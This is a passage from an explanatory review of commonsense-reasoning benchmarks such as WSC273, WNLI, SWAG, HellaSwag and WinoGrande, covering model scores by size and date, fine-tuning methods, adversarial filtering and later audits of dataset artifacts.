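| 760 million | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| 1.3 billion (GPT-3) or 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 70.7% | 76.9% |
| 2.7 billion | – | 82.4% |
| 6.7 billion | – | 85.7% |
| 13 billion | – | 87.9% |
| 175 billion | – | 88.3% |

Neither column shows a sudden jump. The smallest GPT-3 model already answered 181 questions correctly, more than five standard deviations above what guessing would produce. Scores then rose by about 11 points for each tenfold increase in size, up to 13 billion parameters. The last step, a thirteenfold increase, added one correct answer. By then the scores were a few points below the 92 percent people scored in Bender's experiment, so there was little room to improve.

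Arithmetic scores in the same family of models rose suddenly. With worked examples in the prompt, none of the six smallest GPT-3 models got more than 12 percent of two-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 55.5 percent right, and the largest got all of them. The difference in scoring probably explains some of the contrast with schemas. The arithmetic test gives credit only for exactly the right number. In a schema with two candidates, a slight difference between two probabilities is enough to get the answer right, so small improvements in the model show up in the score right away.

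The choice of scoring rule matters within the Winograd results too. Partial scoring shows that the smallest GPT-2 could already do some of the task. Under full scoring, it got 55.7 percent, less than two standard deviations above guessing, while the 760-million-parameter version got 64.5 percent. Those two figures alone might suggest that only the larger model had the ability.

Trinh and Le's first models, which scored close to chance at 51 to 56 percent, would make a better case for emergence if they had been small. In the word-level ones, the table that converts words into numbers alone had about 820 million entries, seven times the total number of parameters in the smallest GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 nevertheless beat them and matched the combination of ten, so size cannot explain their low scores. The training text is a more likely explanation, given how much a single model gained from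 STORIES.

Differences in training text may also explain why GPT-3 models scored about five or six points above GPT-2 models of similar size. GPT-3's training text was broader and included far more of the web. It also contained some of the schemas, although OpenAI estimated that this had only a small effect on the score.

So "emergent" is a poor description of the scores by model size. Developers changed the size, the training text and the architecture between record scores, so the apparent jump by date, from 52.8 percent in 2017 to 63.7, 70.7 and 88.3, does not show the effect of size alone. The scores by date also skip the two orders of magnitude in size between GPT-2 and GPT-3, where the scores of the intermediate GPT-3 models climb steadily.

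### Why it mattered that GPT-3 had no fine-tuning

In 2019, a model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of similar questions scored 90.1 percent on WSC273. It is hard to tell how much that model learned from ordinary text and how much from the fine-tuning questions, including any habits of the people who wrote them. GPT-3 came within two points without that fine-tuning, so a model could learn most of what it needed for a high score by predicting text.

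GPT-3 was also closer to the kind of system the challenge's designers had in mind, since OpenAI had not built or fine-tuned it to resolve pronouns. But it lacked the explicit store of facts they had expected. Whatever it uses instead is spread across its parameters, and nobody entered a rule about trophies or containers.

Worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference. GPT-3 scored 89.7 percent with one example and 88.6 percent with seven, and its scores with zero, one and seven examples all fell within four questions of each other. This makes sense because partial scoring already turns the schema into a task the model does well, without requiring it to interpret a question or phrase an answer.

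GPT-3 did worse when it was asked the question directly. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests from 2019, includes a version of the challenge that asks whether a pronoun and a noun refer to the same thing. Without examples, GPT-3 models of every size scored between 57 and 66 percent on its development questions, and larger models were not clearly better. With 32 examples, the largest model scored 80.1 percent on the test questions. The steady rise on WSC273 therefore depended partly on testing the models by comparing two finished sentences.

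The largest model scored 70.2 percent on WinoGrande without examples, 18 points below its score on the original schemas and 24 points below human accuracy.

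## How fine-tuning took scores from 72 to 90 percent

Models before GPT-3 had also done badly when researchers turned schemas into yes-or-no questions. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English language tasks into one benchmark with a public leaderboard. One of the tasks, WNLI, was a version of the Winograd challenge. For about a year, no program on the leaderboard scored higher on WNLI than a program that always answered "no".

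### Schemas as inference questions

In WNLI, a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence contains the ambiguous pronoun, and the second repeats part of it with a candidate in the pronoun's place. He, Liu and colleagues (2019) give this example in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*: "The cookstove was warming the kitchen, and the lamplight made it seem even warmer." WNLI pairs this sentence with three others, in which the lamplight made the cookstove, the kitchen or the lamplight seem even warmer. Only the one about the kitchen follows, and each pair is scored separately.

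A program that answers "no" to all three gets two of them right. The correct answer is "no" for 65 percent of the 146 questions in the WNLI test set, so a program that always answers "no" gets 95 right.

WNLI had only 634 training questions, and a program built on BERT in the usual way had to train a new output layer on them from scratch. The program was also given only one candidate at a time. Lamplight could plausibly make a cookstove seem warmer, and the cookstove can be ruled out only by comparing it with the kitchen. Researchers use a development set to check progress before submitting to the leaderboard, but some of its second sentences also appeared in the training set with the opposite answer. A model that had memorised the training questions got these wrong. Wang and colleagues warned that WNLI scores would not correspond systematically to scores on the original task.

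Some researchers concluded that the task was broken. In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman note that BERT's developers left out what they called "the problematic WNLI set". Nangia and Bowman defended the task because people scored about 96 percent on it, among the highest human scores in the benchmark. They blamed the failures on the fact that neural networks struggle to learn from small training sets with no simple cues. According to *SuperGLUE* (2019), many teams had submitted the most common answer for every example.

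### Turning the questions back

In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and four co-authors, most of them at Oxford, turned WNLI's sentence pairs back into pronoun problems. Their program, described in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, compares the two sentences to find the pronoun and the noun that replaced it. It adds the other nouns in the first sentence as candidates, puts a blank where the pronoun was, and has BERT score each candidate. It answers "yes" only if the noun that replaced the pronoun gets the highest score.

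This lets the program compare candidates, so it no longer needs a threshold for how plausible a sentence must be to count as following from another. It also reuses BERT's training in filling in blanks, so there is no new output layer to train.

Without fine-tuning, BERT answered 96 of the 146 converted questions correctly, or 65.8 percent. That was only one more than a program that always answers "no", but well above the roughly 50 to 59 percent expected from choosing at random among the two to five candidates. Most of BERT's improvement over always answering "no" came after the Oxford team fine-tuned it on similar sentences, which raised the score to 109, or 74.7 percent. The team did not use WNLI's own training questions, many of which come from the same schemas as WSC273.

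### A training set from Wikipedia and one from students

The team built one training set, MaskedWiki, automatically. Their program searched English Wikipedia for passages in which the same noun occurs twice, replaced the second occurrence with a blank, and offered the other nouns in the passage as wrong answers. The missing noun was the right answer, so nobody had to label the examples. This produced about 130 million examples, from which the team drew 2.4 million at random.

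Of 200 examples checked by hand, 45 percent were judged hard, 45.5 percent easy and 8.5 percent impossible to answer from the passage. The remaining 1 percent were parsing errors. In one of the impossible examples, the golfers Palmer and Crenshaw use the same model of putter, and the reader has to guess whose putter got the nickname "Little Ben".

The other training set was DPR (Definite Pronoun Resolution), the collection of sentence pairs that Rahman and Ng's students wrote in 2012. Its training portion has 1,322 sentences, six of which the team removed because they also appear in WSC273.

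| Fine-tuning of BERT | WSC273 | WNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 65.8% |
| MaskedWiki | 61.9% | 71.2% |
| DPR | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| MaskedWiki, then DPR | 72.5% | 74.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on WSC273 came from the 1,316 student sentences, which added 26 correct answers. The 2.4 million Wikipedia examples from MaskedWiki added none by themselves and three when used before the student sentences. Kocijan and others also built WikiCREM, a second Wikipedia collection in which only personal names were hidden. Kocijan and colleagues list a WSC273 score of 71.8 percent for the model trained on it, slightly lower than with MaskedWiki.

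One likely reason for the difference is that DPR's sentences come in pairs and MaskedWiki's do not. The Oxford team tested this by halving DPR in two ways. Keeping one sentence from every pair gave 66.3 percent on WSC273, while keeping the same number of sentences as complete pairs gave 70.3. The gap is only 11 questions, but it makes sense, because a model trained on both sentences of a pair cannot get both right unless it uses the special word.

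Fine-tuning on DPR also raised the score of a smaller BERT by about 6 points and that of OpenAI's first GPT model by about 12. This surprised the team, because Juri Opitz and Anette Frank had gained little on WSC273 from the same sentences in 2018.

### The loss function

A loss function gives a number for how wrong a model's output is, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. The Oxford team used

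L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α × max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

Here s is the sentence with a blank in place of the pronoun, c₁ is the correct candidate, and c₂ is the wrong one. P(c | s) is the probability the model assigns to candidate c in the blank. If a candidate has several tokens, log P is the average of the tokens' log probabilities, as in the scoring method described earlier.

The first term, −log P(c₁ | s), is large when the model gives the correct candidate a low probability. It doesn't depend on the wrong candidate's probability, so a model could reduce it while still rating the wrong candidate as more likely. The second term compares the two candidates. It is zero when log P(c₁ | s) exceeds log P(c₂ | s) by at least the margin β, and otherwise it grows with the shortfall. The weight α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

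For MaskedWiki, the team chose α = 20 and β = 0.2 after trying three values of each. A margin of 0.2 in natural logarithms means that the correct candidate must be about 22 percent more probable than the wrong one. The following probabilities are invented:

| P(trophy) | P(suitcase) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.30 | 12.11 | 14.41 |
| 0.16 | 0.15 | 1.83 | 2.71 | 4.54 |
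| 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

If the trophy is the right answer, the model is wrong in the first row and right in the other two. The second row still carries a penalty because the trophy is only slightly ahead.

Pengcheng He and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much a similar comparison term improved accuracy. Their program combined BERT's blank-filling score with a second score for how well the candidate matched the pronoun in context, and they fine-tuned it on DPR. It scored 75.1 percent on the Winograd collection with the comparison term and 71.9 percent without it.

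The same program scored 83.6 percent on WNLI, and 89.0 percent when the answers of six saved versions were combined by vote. So a program could score close to 90 percent on WNLI and still miss a quarter of the original schemas. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because WNLI's test questions use different sentences and always answering "no" on it earns 65 percent.

### RoBERTa and WinoGrande

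RoBERTa is a version of BERT with the same architecture, trained for longer and on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 13. For WNLI, its developers used the pronoun format and the Oxford team's margin loss. With this method they could train only on questions whose answer is "yes", so they had to leave out more than half of the training questions.

*RoBERTa* (2019) reports that its combination of several fine-tuned models scored 89.0 percent on WNLI. Kocijan and colleagues date this result to June 2019, but the paper appeared in July and gives the leaderboard as of July 25. By then another pretrained model, XLNet, was ahead with 90.4 percent, or two more correct answers.

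In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) raised the score on WSC273 itself to 90.1 percent. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on their WinoGrande sentences, then tested it on WSC273 without training it on any other schemas. It got 246 of the 273 questions right. Their paper first appeared in July 2019, but the review dates this result to November, which is consistent with RoBERTa's release in late July.

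Sakaguchi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on DPR, so we can roughly separate the effect of the model from that of the training set:

| Model and fine-tuning set | WSC273 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DPR | 71.4% | 195 |
| RoBERTa, DPR | 83.1% | 227 |
| RoBERTa, WinoGrande | 90.1% | 246 |

The number of correct answers rose by 32 when the model changed and by another 19 when the training set changed. By this count, the better model accounts for a little over 60 percent of the gain. It was not meaningfully larger than BERT, since both have 24 layers of the same design.

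The model's share is approximate. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on all 1,886 DPR sentences, while the Oxford team trained BERT on 1,316 and kept the rest for checking. The two groups also presented the sentences to the model differently. Sakaguchi and colleagues report no WSC273 score for BERT fine-tuned on WinoGrande, so the split between model and data might differ if the data were changed first. Their table gives 72.2 percent for BERT with DPR, but He and colleagues attribute that figure to BERT trained on both MaskedWiki and DPR. Using 72.2 percent would lower the model's share only slightly.

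The extra training data helped much less on related tests. Training on WinoGrande instead of DPR raised the score on WSC273 by seven points, but it gained only three questions out of 146 on SuperGLUE's version of the challenge, even with further training on that version. On 80 prose passages of the kind used in the 2016 competition, it gained one question. Sakaguchi and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on WinoGrande's own questions, varying the number of training sentences. Increasing the number fourfold, from 2,558 to 10,234, raised the score from 67.6 to 74.7 percent, while a second fourfold increase, to 40,938, raised it by less, to 79.1 percent.

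RoBERTa has about 355 million parameters. The GPT-3 model of nearly the same size scored 17 points lower on WSC273 without fine-tuning.

Whether 90.1 percent counts as human performance depends on the human baseline. Individual workers averaged 92.1 percent in Bender's experiment, two points higher. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured 96.5 percent with their own crowd workers, apparently by taking the majority answer of three people for each question.

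### How much the format matters

The success on WNLI raised the possibility that some of the progress might have come from changing how programs answered the question, with little change in what the models could do. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, using SuperGLUE's yes-or-no version of the challenge. They reported that the best leaderboard score on that version had jumped from 64 percent with BERT to 89 percent with RoBERTa.

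They used RoBERTa throughout and varied what they call the task formalization, which covers what the model reads, how the loss is calculated, and whether the program reuses the model's pretrained ability to fill in blanks. They fine-tuned the model 60 times in each of six formats, with different random seeds and training settings. The test scores below come from combining the five best models in each format.

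| What the model reads | Candidates in training | How the program answers | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked pronoun and noun | One at a time | Yes or no | 80% |
| Noun in place of the pronoun | One at a time | Yes or no | 67% |
| Noun in place of the pronoun | One at a time | Picks the best candidate | 86% |
| Noun in place of the pronoun | Together, with separate probabilities | Picks the best candidate | 77% |
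| Noun in place of the pronoun | Together, sharing one total probability | Picks the best candidate | 77% |
| Blank in place of the pronoun | Together, sharing one total probability | Picks the best candidate | 86% |

The scores range from 67 percent, barely above what a program would get by always giving the most common answer, to 86. The format scoring 67 percent and the first of the formats scoring 86 use the same input and the same loss. They differ only in the final step, where the lower-scoring format accepts a noun if its probability exceeds one half and the higher-scoring one compares it with the other candidates. The comparison lets a program reach the right answer by eliminating worse ones. SuperGLUE did not supply the other candidates, so researchers had to extract them from the sentence with a separate tool. Liu and colleagues argue that using these candidates raises scores without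 much change in the model's ability to reason, and that benchmark designers should either supply them or forbid their use.

The size of the effect is harder to determine. The paper's text puts the gain from comparing candidates at 6 points, but the scores in its table differ by 19. The difference between SuperGLUE's original format and the blank-filling format is 21.1 points on the validation questions (10.5 with BERT), but only 6 on the test. The test has only 146 questions and the validation set 104, and results varied a lot between training runs. In the format that Sakaguchi and colleagues used, the standard deviation on the validation questions was 7 points, compared with 2 for blank-filling. A team that tried many settings and reported its best run could therefore gain several points by luck.

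Format probably explains less of the rise on WSC273. The programs that scored 72.5 and 90.1 percent both chose between candidates rather than answering yes or no. The first filled in blanks, a format that did well in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The second used the format in the table's fifth row, which scored 77. If anything, the change of format should have lowered the second program's score, though the disadvantage may be smaller with 40,000 training sentences than with a few hundred.

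### The scores by date

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes another BERT program, by Yu-Ping Ruan and colleagues, that scored 71.1 percent a month before the Oxford result. It used BERT's training in judging whether one sentence follows another in a text. In August 2019, Ye and colleagues reported 75.5 percent after training BERT on both DPR and material from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

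| Date | Program | Fine-tuned on schema-like sentences? | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Quan Liu's team, cause-effect pairs | No | 52.8% | 144 |
| 2018 | Emami and colleagues, web search and rules | No | 57.1% | 156 |
| June 2018 | Trinh and Le, fourteen language models | No | 63.7% | 174 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% | 193 |
| April 2019 | Ruan and colleagues, BERT | Yes | 71.1% | 194 |
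| May 2019 | Oxford team, BERT | Yes | 72.5% | 198 |
| July 2019 | He and colleagues, BERT | Yes | 75.1% | 214 of 285 |
| August 2019 | Ye and colleagues, BERT | Yes | 75.5% | 206 |
| November 2019 | Sakaguchi and colleagues, RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% | 246 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% | 241 |

He and colleagues used the 285-sentence version of the collection, so their score is not strictly comparable with the others. Among the fine-tuned programs, the large jump came only with RoBERTa.

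After 2019, most researchers working on schemas reported results on WinoGrande instead. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on it with worked examples in the prompt, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

### The objection to training on schemas

The test's designers saw no point in training a program on schemas, so none of the fine-tuned programs was quite what they had wanted to examine. In April 2011, the computational linguist Ed Hovy warned Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably work out how to pass. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his program, and he and the test's designers later wrote in a review that he had proved Hovy right.

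Kocijan and colleagues argue that for a narrow test made of many short questions, someone can probably always collect a similar training set. A model trained on that set may learn features of the task without using the knowledge people use. Even if it has learned that small objects fit better in large containers, it may be able to apply this only when resolving pronouns.

One result from Sakaguchi and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning on WinoGrande teaches more than how to resolve pronouns. They took a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande and tested it on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. With no COPA training, the model scored 84.4 percent, close to the 86.4 percent of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on COPA. Training on both sets gave 90.6 percent. The researchers took this as a sign that WinoGrande can teach commonsense knowledge useful for other tasks,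 but warned that high scores across these tests might reflect biases in the questions.

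## Larger commonsense tests built to resist shortcuts

RoBERTa scored 90.1 percent on WSC273, but Sakaguchi and colleagues did not take this as proof that it had common sense. They suspected that the older tests contained patterns a model could exploit, so they designed WinoGrande to have fewer. They relied mainly on adversarial filtering, in which researchers run a model on candidate questions and remove or replace the ones it answers easily. The technique was about a year old by then, and a new model had already nearly matched human performance on the first test that used it.

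### SWAG and its machine-written endings

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced that first test, *SWAG*. They made its 113,000 questions from pairs of consecutive video captions. Each question gives one caption and the opening words of the next, and the program picks one of four endings. In one example, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in a wrong one she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

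The right ending is simply the rest of the real caption. Wrong endings are harder to get, because people who write them fall into habits of wording that a program can learn to spot without understanding the question. The researchers therefore had a language model write 1,023 endings for each caption, and searched among these for the ones that were hardest to tell from real captions:

1. Give each caption nine of its machine-written endings.
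2. Split the captions at random into 80 and 20 percent, and train a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. Run the classifier on the smaller part. For each caption there, take out two wrong endings that it recognises easily and put in others that it finds more convincing.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60 percent to nearly the level of guessing. It combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending, how predictable its words were and which short phrases it contained. The researchers chose not to filter on whether an event was physically possible, because they wanted to test that.

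Crowd workers then compared each real ending with five of the surviving machine-written ones. They ranked the real ending first or second 74 percent of the time, and in those cases the researchers kept it as the right answer. People scored 88 percent on the finished questions and the best program scored 59 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

BERT appeared about two months later and scored 86.7 percent after fine-tuning. The New York Times ran the headline "Finally, a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence."

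### What BERT had learned

Some of the same researchers then studied how BERT had done it. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on SWAG's endings alone, without the captions. It still scored 74.8 percent, so it could answer most questions without knowing what had happened before. When they kept the captions but shuffled the words inside each ending, the score dropped by less than ten points. With the captions removed and the words shuffled, BERT scored 60.4 percent, slightly more than the best earlier program had scored on the unaltered questions.

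BERT learned some of this only after its original training. It needed just 64 of SWAG's training questions to beat the earlier record, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT were "rapid surface learners", which had mostly learned to tell human prose from machine prose during fine-tuning.

The filter had been too weak to detect that difference, but a stronger filter would not have fixed SWAG. When the researchers reran the procedure with BERT as the classifier, on endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75 percent. Replacing endings does little if nearly all of them are recognisably machine-written. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

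### HellaSwag

HellaSwag, released in May 2019, used a better text generator, GPT, to write the wrong endings and a better filter, the larger version of BERT, to select them. Of its 70,000 questions, 25,000 are based on video captions and 45,000 on articles from the how-to website WikiHow. In a question about driving, one wrong ending is to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

Longer endings were easier for both BERT and people, since each added sentence gave GPT another chance to write something odd. After filtering, BERT scored about 35 percent on one-sentence WikiHow endings, 40 percent on two-sentence endings and 50 percent on three-sentence endings. The researchers chose two sentences as a compromise.

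People scored 95.6 percent on HellaSwag, while BERT, the best model tested, scored 47.3 percent. What BERT learned from SWAG mostly did not carry over to HellaSwag. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6 percent on HellaSwag, although the two tests have the same format and share a source of captions.

The 48-point gap is a weaker measure of the distance between people and machines than it seems, because the researchers selected for questions that were hard for BERT and easy for people. BERT did badly partly because the filter had removed wrong endings that it recognised, and people did well partly because the researchers had replaced wrong endings that workers found realistic. On the questions based on video captions, people's accuracy rose from 60 percent before those replacements to 94 percent after several rounds of them. The filter could only exploit weaknesses that BERT had, so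 HellaSwag does show that BERT failed on a very large number of questions that people find easy, but it does not show how much better a model would have to be to pass.

An experiment with weaker filters supports this reading. When the researchers used the smaller version of BERT as the filter, the larger version, which is three times the size, scored 63 percent on the resulting WikiHow questions. The larger model had a considerable advantage, but not enough to solve the test.

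Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing would close the gap. They plotted existing models' accuracy against the hours of training each would need on a fast consumer graphics card, and extended the line. It reached human accuracy at about a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years on one card or about 14 months on 100,000 cards. The estimate assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware. By 2025, Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 92 percent when shown all four endings together.

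The HellaSwag paper anticipated that models would eventually solve the test, and proposed then making another in the same format, using the newest models to write and filter the wrong endings.

### How WinoGrande's authors collected their sentences

To build WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues collected more questions than they needed and deleted the easy ones. They could not use SWAG's procedure directly because a schema has only two candidate answers, both already in the sentence, so there is no supply of wrong answers to choose from.

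Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the sentences for WinoGrande in pairs, at 40 cents a pair. Because workers tend to write the same kinds of sentence repeatedly, each pair had to include a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70 percent of its words with the other sentence in the pair. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender, others about two objects. Three other workers then checked each question. It was kept if most of them chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one candidate was clearly more plausible, and if the words around the blank did not give the answer away.

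| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Workers write pairs | about 77,000 |
| Other workers check them | about 53,000 |
| Researchers set aside 6,000 to train the filter | about 47,000 |
| AFLite deletes the easy ones | 12,282 |

### AFLite step by step

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, works on embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a piece of text. Texts that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The procedure runs as follows:

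1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on the 6,000 questions set aside, then use it to compute an embedding for each of the remaining 47,000.
2. Draw 10,000 of these at random and train a linear classifier to predict from the embedding whether the first or the second candidate is right. Let it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. Give each question a score, which is the share of predictions about it that were correct.
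4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75 percent.
5. Start again from step 2 with what is left. Stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 questions or when fewer than 10,000 remain.

At this rate, cutting 47,000 questions to 12,282 takes about 70 rounds. The slow part, computing the embeddings, happens only once, whereas SWAG's procedure retrains its classifier every round.

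A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it cannot work through a sentence. If many such classifiers, each trained on different questions, all get the same question right, the embeddings contain a regularity that runs through the whole collection. Before filtering, questions whose answer was the first candidate formed a visibly different cluster from those whose answer was the second. Afterwards the two clusters largely overlapped. Deleting questions at random or using a filter based on single words left the clusters almost as far apart as before.

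In one of the deleted pairs, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (in the other version, very strong). A program can match these words by tone, since "beginner" and "weak" are both unfavorable and "advanced" and "strong" are both favorable. In a pair that survived, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time (in the other version, more time) to get ready for school. Matching by tone doesn't work here because "nine" and "six" are neither favorable nor unfavorable.

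### What the filter cannot tell apart

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) develops AFLite into a general method and counts it as an advantage that nobody has to know beforehand which patterns to look for. This helps because test writers often don't notice their own habits. But because the filter doesn't identify the patterns it detects, it can't separate shortcuts from legitimate patterns.

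In the climbing pair, thinking about climbing leads to the same answer as matching tone, which is that the weak person uses the beginner wall. AFLite takes its embeddings from a copy of RoBERTa trained on 5,000 WinoGrande questions. If that copy could answer some questions without shortcuts, its embeddings would contain those answers, and the linear classifiers could extract them. AFLite would then delete those questions along with the ones that RoBERTa had answered by matching tone.

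WinoGrande's filtered set has 9,248 training questions, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for the final test. The researchers also released nearly 32,000 of the deleted questions as extra training material, which brings the training set to 40,938. More than three quarters of the training questions therefore failed the filter that all the test questions passed. A RoBERTa model trained only on the 9,248 filtered questions scored no better than chance on the filtered test, but one trained on 10,234 questions from the full training set scored 74.7 percent.

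So RoBERTa learned something from the deleted questions that also worked on the questions AFLite had kept. The shortcuts may still have been present in the test, but too faint for a linear classifier to find. Or RoBERTa may have learned a real skill from the deleted questions, in which case AFLite had removed good questions along with bad ones. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

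The filter made the test harder for the programs that existed in 2019. Emami and colleagues' web-search program scored 57.1 percent on WSC273 but 49.6 percent on WinoGrande, where Trinh and Le's language models scored 50.9 percent. RoBERTa fine-tuned on DPR dropped from 83.1 percent on WSC273 to 58.9 percent on WinoGrande. When Sakaguchi and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the words next to the blank, it scored exactly 50 percent, which suggests that the crudest associations were mostly gone.

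### From 79 to 91 percent

The best score in the WinoGrande paper was RoBERTa's 79.1 percent, against 94.0 for people. The researchers estimated that the models of the time would need more than 118,000 training questions to reach the human level. Larger models later closed most of the gap. In Kocijan and colleagues' table, the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a larger pretrained model, scored 84.6 percent in 2020. Another T5 program, trained on WinoGrande and general question-answering tasks, scored 89.4 percent the same year. In 2021 a third, UNICORN, scored 91.3 percent after training on WinoGrande and another collection, Rainbow.

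The remaining gap of three points may not be a gap between UNICORN and a typical person. The human figure is the majority answer of three workers. If each worker is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³,

which equals 0.94 when p is about 0.85. In practice people tend to stumble on the same hard questions, so individual accuracy was probably higher than 85 percent, but it was probably also lower than 94. UNICORN may already have matched an individual worker.

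Kocijan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same score. WinoGrande was meant to hold out until machines could reason with common sense, but they judge that models beat it within two years without much progress in commonsense reasoning.

They also found that many of the filtered sentences were not proper schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the program must pick who has had terrible nerves. "Anxiety" and "nerves" occur together so often that a program can pick Robert from that association alone. In another, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because one of the two "were square", which the sentence has already stated. In a third, two duellists choose a knife over a gun because one of the weapons "could partially injure them", and the intended meaning is unclear.

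Filtering also broke up many of the pairs, because AFLite scores each sentence separately and can delete one while keeping its partner. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of unpaired questions at about one third, but Kocijan and colleagues counted them and got 56 percent. Pairing guaranteed that a rule ignoring the special word would score 50 percent, and that guarantee doesn't hold for the unpaired questions. This may not make the test easier. AFLite deletes the sentence that fits the pattern, so a program that relies on the pattern could do worse than guessing on the sentences that remain. In either case, the score is harder to interpret than it was under Levesque's design.

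### SuperGLUE and a comparison of release scores

SuperGLUE includes a yes-or-no version of the Winograd challenge, with 804 questions made from the public schemas and from prose passages. It also includes COPA, a cause-and-effect test from 2011 with 1,000 questions.

The table compares five tests. The last column gives a later result for each, which is not necessarily the highest to date.

| Test | Released | People | Best early score | Later score |
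|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2011 | 99% | 65.4% | 90.6% (RoBERTa, 2019) |
| SWAG | August 2018 | 88% | 59% | 86.7% (BERT, 2018) |
| SuperGLUE's Winograd task | 2019 | 100% | 64% | 89.0% (RoBERTa, 2019) |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6% | 47.3% | 92% (Qwen 2.5, in a 2025 audit) |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 94.0% | 79.1% | 91.3% (UNICORN, 2021) |

Filtering did not reliably make tests last longer. The gap between human and model scores on SWAG fell from 29 points to almost none in about two months, while COPA, which nobody had filtered against a neural network, still had a gap of more than eight points after eight years. HellaSwag lasted longer than SWAG, and its makers had filtered it against a much better model. But a filtered test's early scores depend on the choice of filter, so they are not directly comparable with COPA's 65 percent.

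The human scores are not uniform either. SuperGLUE reports 100 percent for people on its Winograd task, but the workers Bender tested got 92.1 percent on the schemas that make up much of that task. HellaSwag's 95.6 percent is the accuracy of the majority answer among five workers.

### An audit of HellaSwag

HellaSwag was designed so that the endings alone would not reveal the answer. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked whether that still held for newer models. They gave ten models the four endings without the context, and all scored well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Llama 3.2, a small model with about a billion parameters, got roughly 47 percent right. In 2019, BERT needed both the context and thousands of training questions to reach that score.

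In the audit, about 68 percent of the models' answers stayed the same when the question was removed. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question text plays no decisive part in most items. This overstates the result, because two answers can agree by chance, and a model may choose an ending for its style in one case and for its fit with the context in the other. Accuracy shows the role of the context more clearly. When Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters rated each ending separately, it scored about 62 percent without the context and 84 percent with it, so the context removed more than half of its errors. A large part of the score is available without any reasoning about what happens next, but the model does use the context for much of the rest.

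Some questions contain clues that let almost any model answer them without the context. All ten models answered the same 18 percent of the questions correctly this way. One clue is the length of the endings. Llama was right 72 percent of the time when the correct ending was the longest of the four, and 59 percent of the time when it was not.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, look for faults in all 10,042 questions of the public validation set.

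| Fault | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Language errors in the question text | 30.9% |
| Language errors in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| Language errors in at least one wrong ending | 68.6% |
| At least one garbled or nonsensical wrong ending | 85.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| A wrong ending is the best one | 1.1% |

Models did worse on questions with errors in the text or the correct ending, and slightly better when the errors were in the wrong endings. One wrong ending recommends using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which a reader can reject without knowing anything about cars. GPT generated these endings in 2019, and they contained flaws that BERT could not detect but later models can.

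The 85.1 percent figure should be treated with caution, because two people who checked 100 of the questions agreed on this fault only 40 percent of the time. Gemini's judgments matched one person's on 79 questions and the other's on 47. Agreement on language errors was higher, at 69 percent or more for every pairing. In an earlier check, in 2023, Edwin Chen found errors in 36 percent of 300 questions, but he looked for fewer kinds of fault.

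Models could also answer correctly without the context because the test questions were in their training text. Chizhov and colleagues think this is not the main cause, because the models also kept their wrong answers when the context was removed. Nor were models more likely to keep the same answer on questions that had a close match in HellaSwag's own training set. They concede that they cannot rule out this explanation for models whose training text is secret.

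They ran similar checks on other tests with Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks and offers two answers. Global PIQA is a later version that people corrected by hand, and the figures here are for its English questions.

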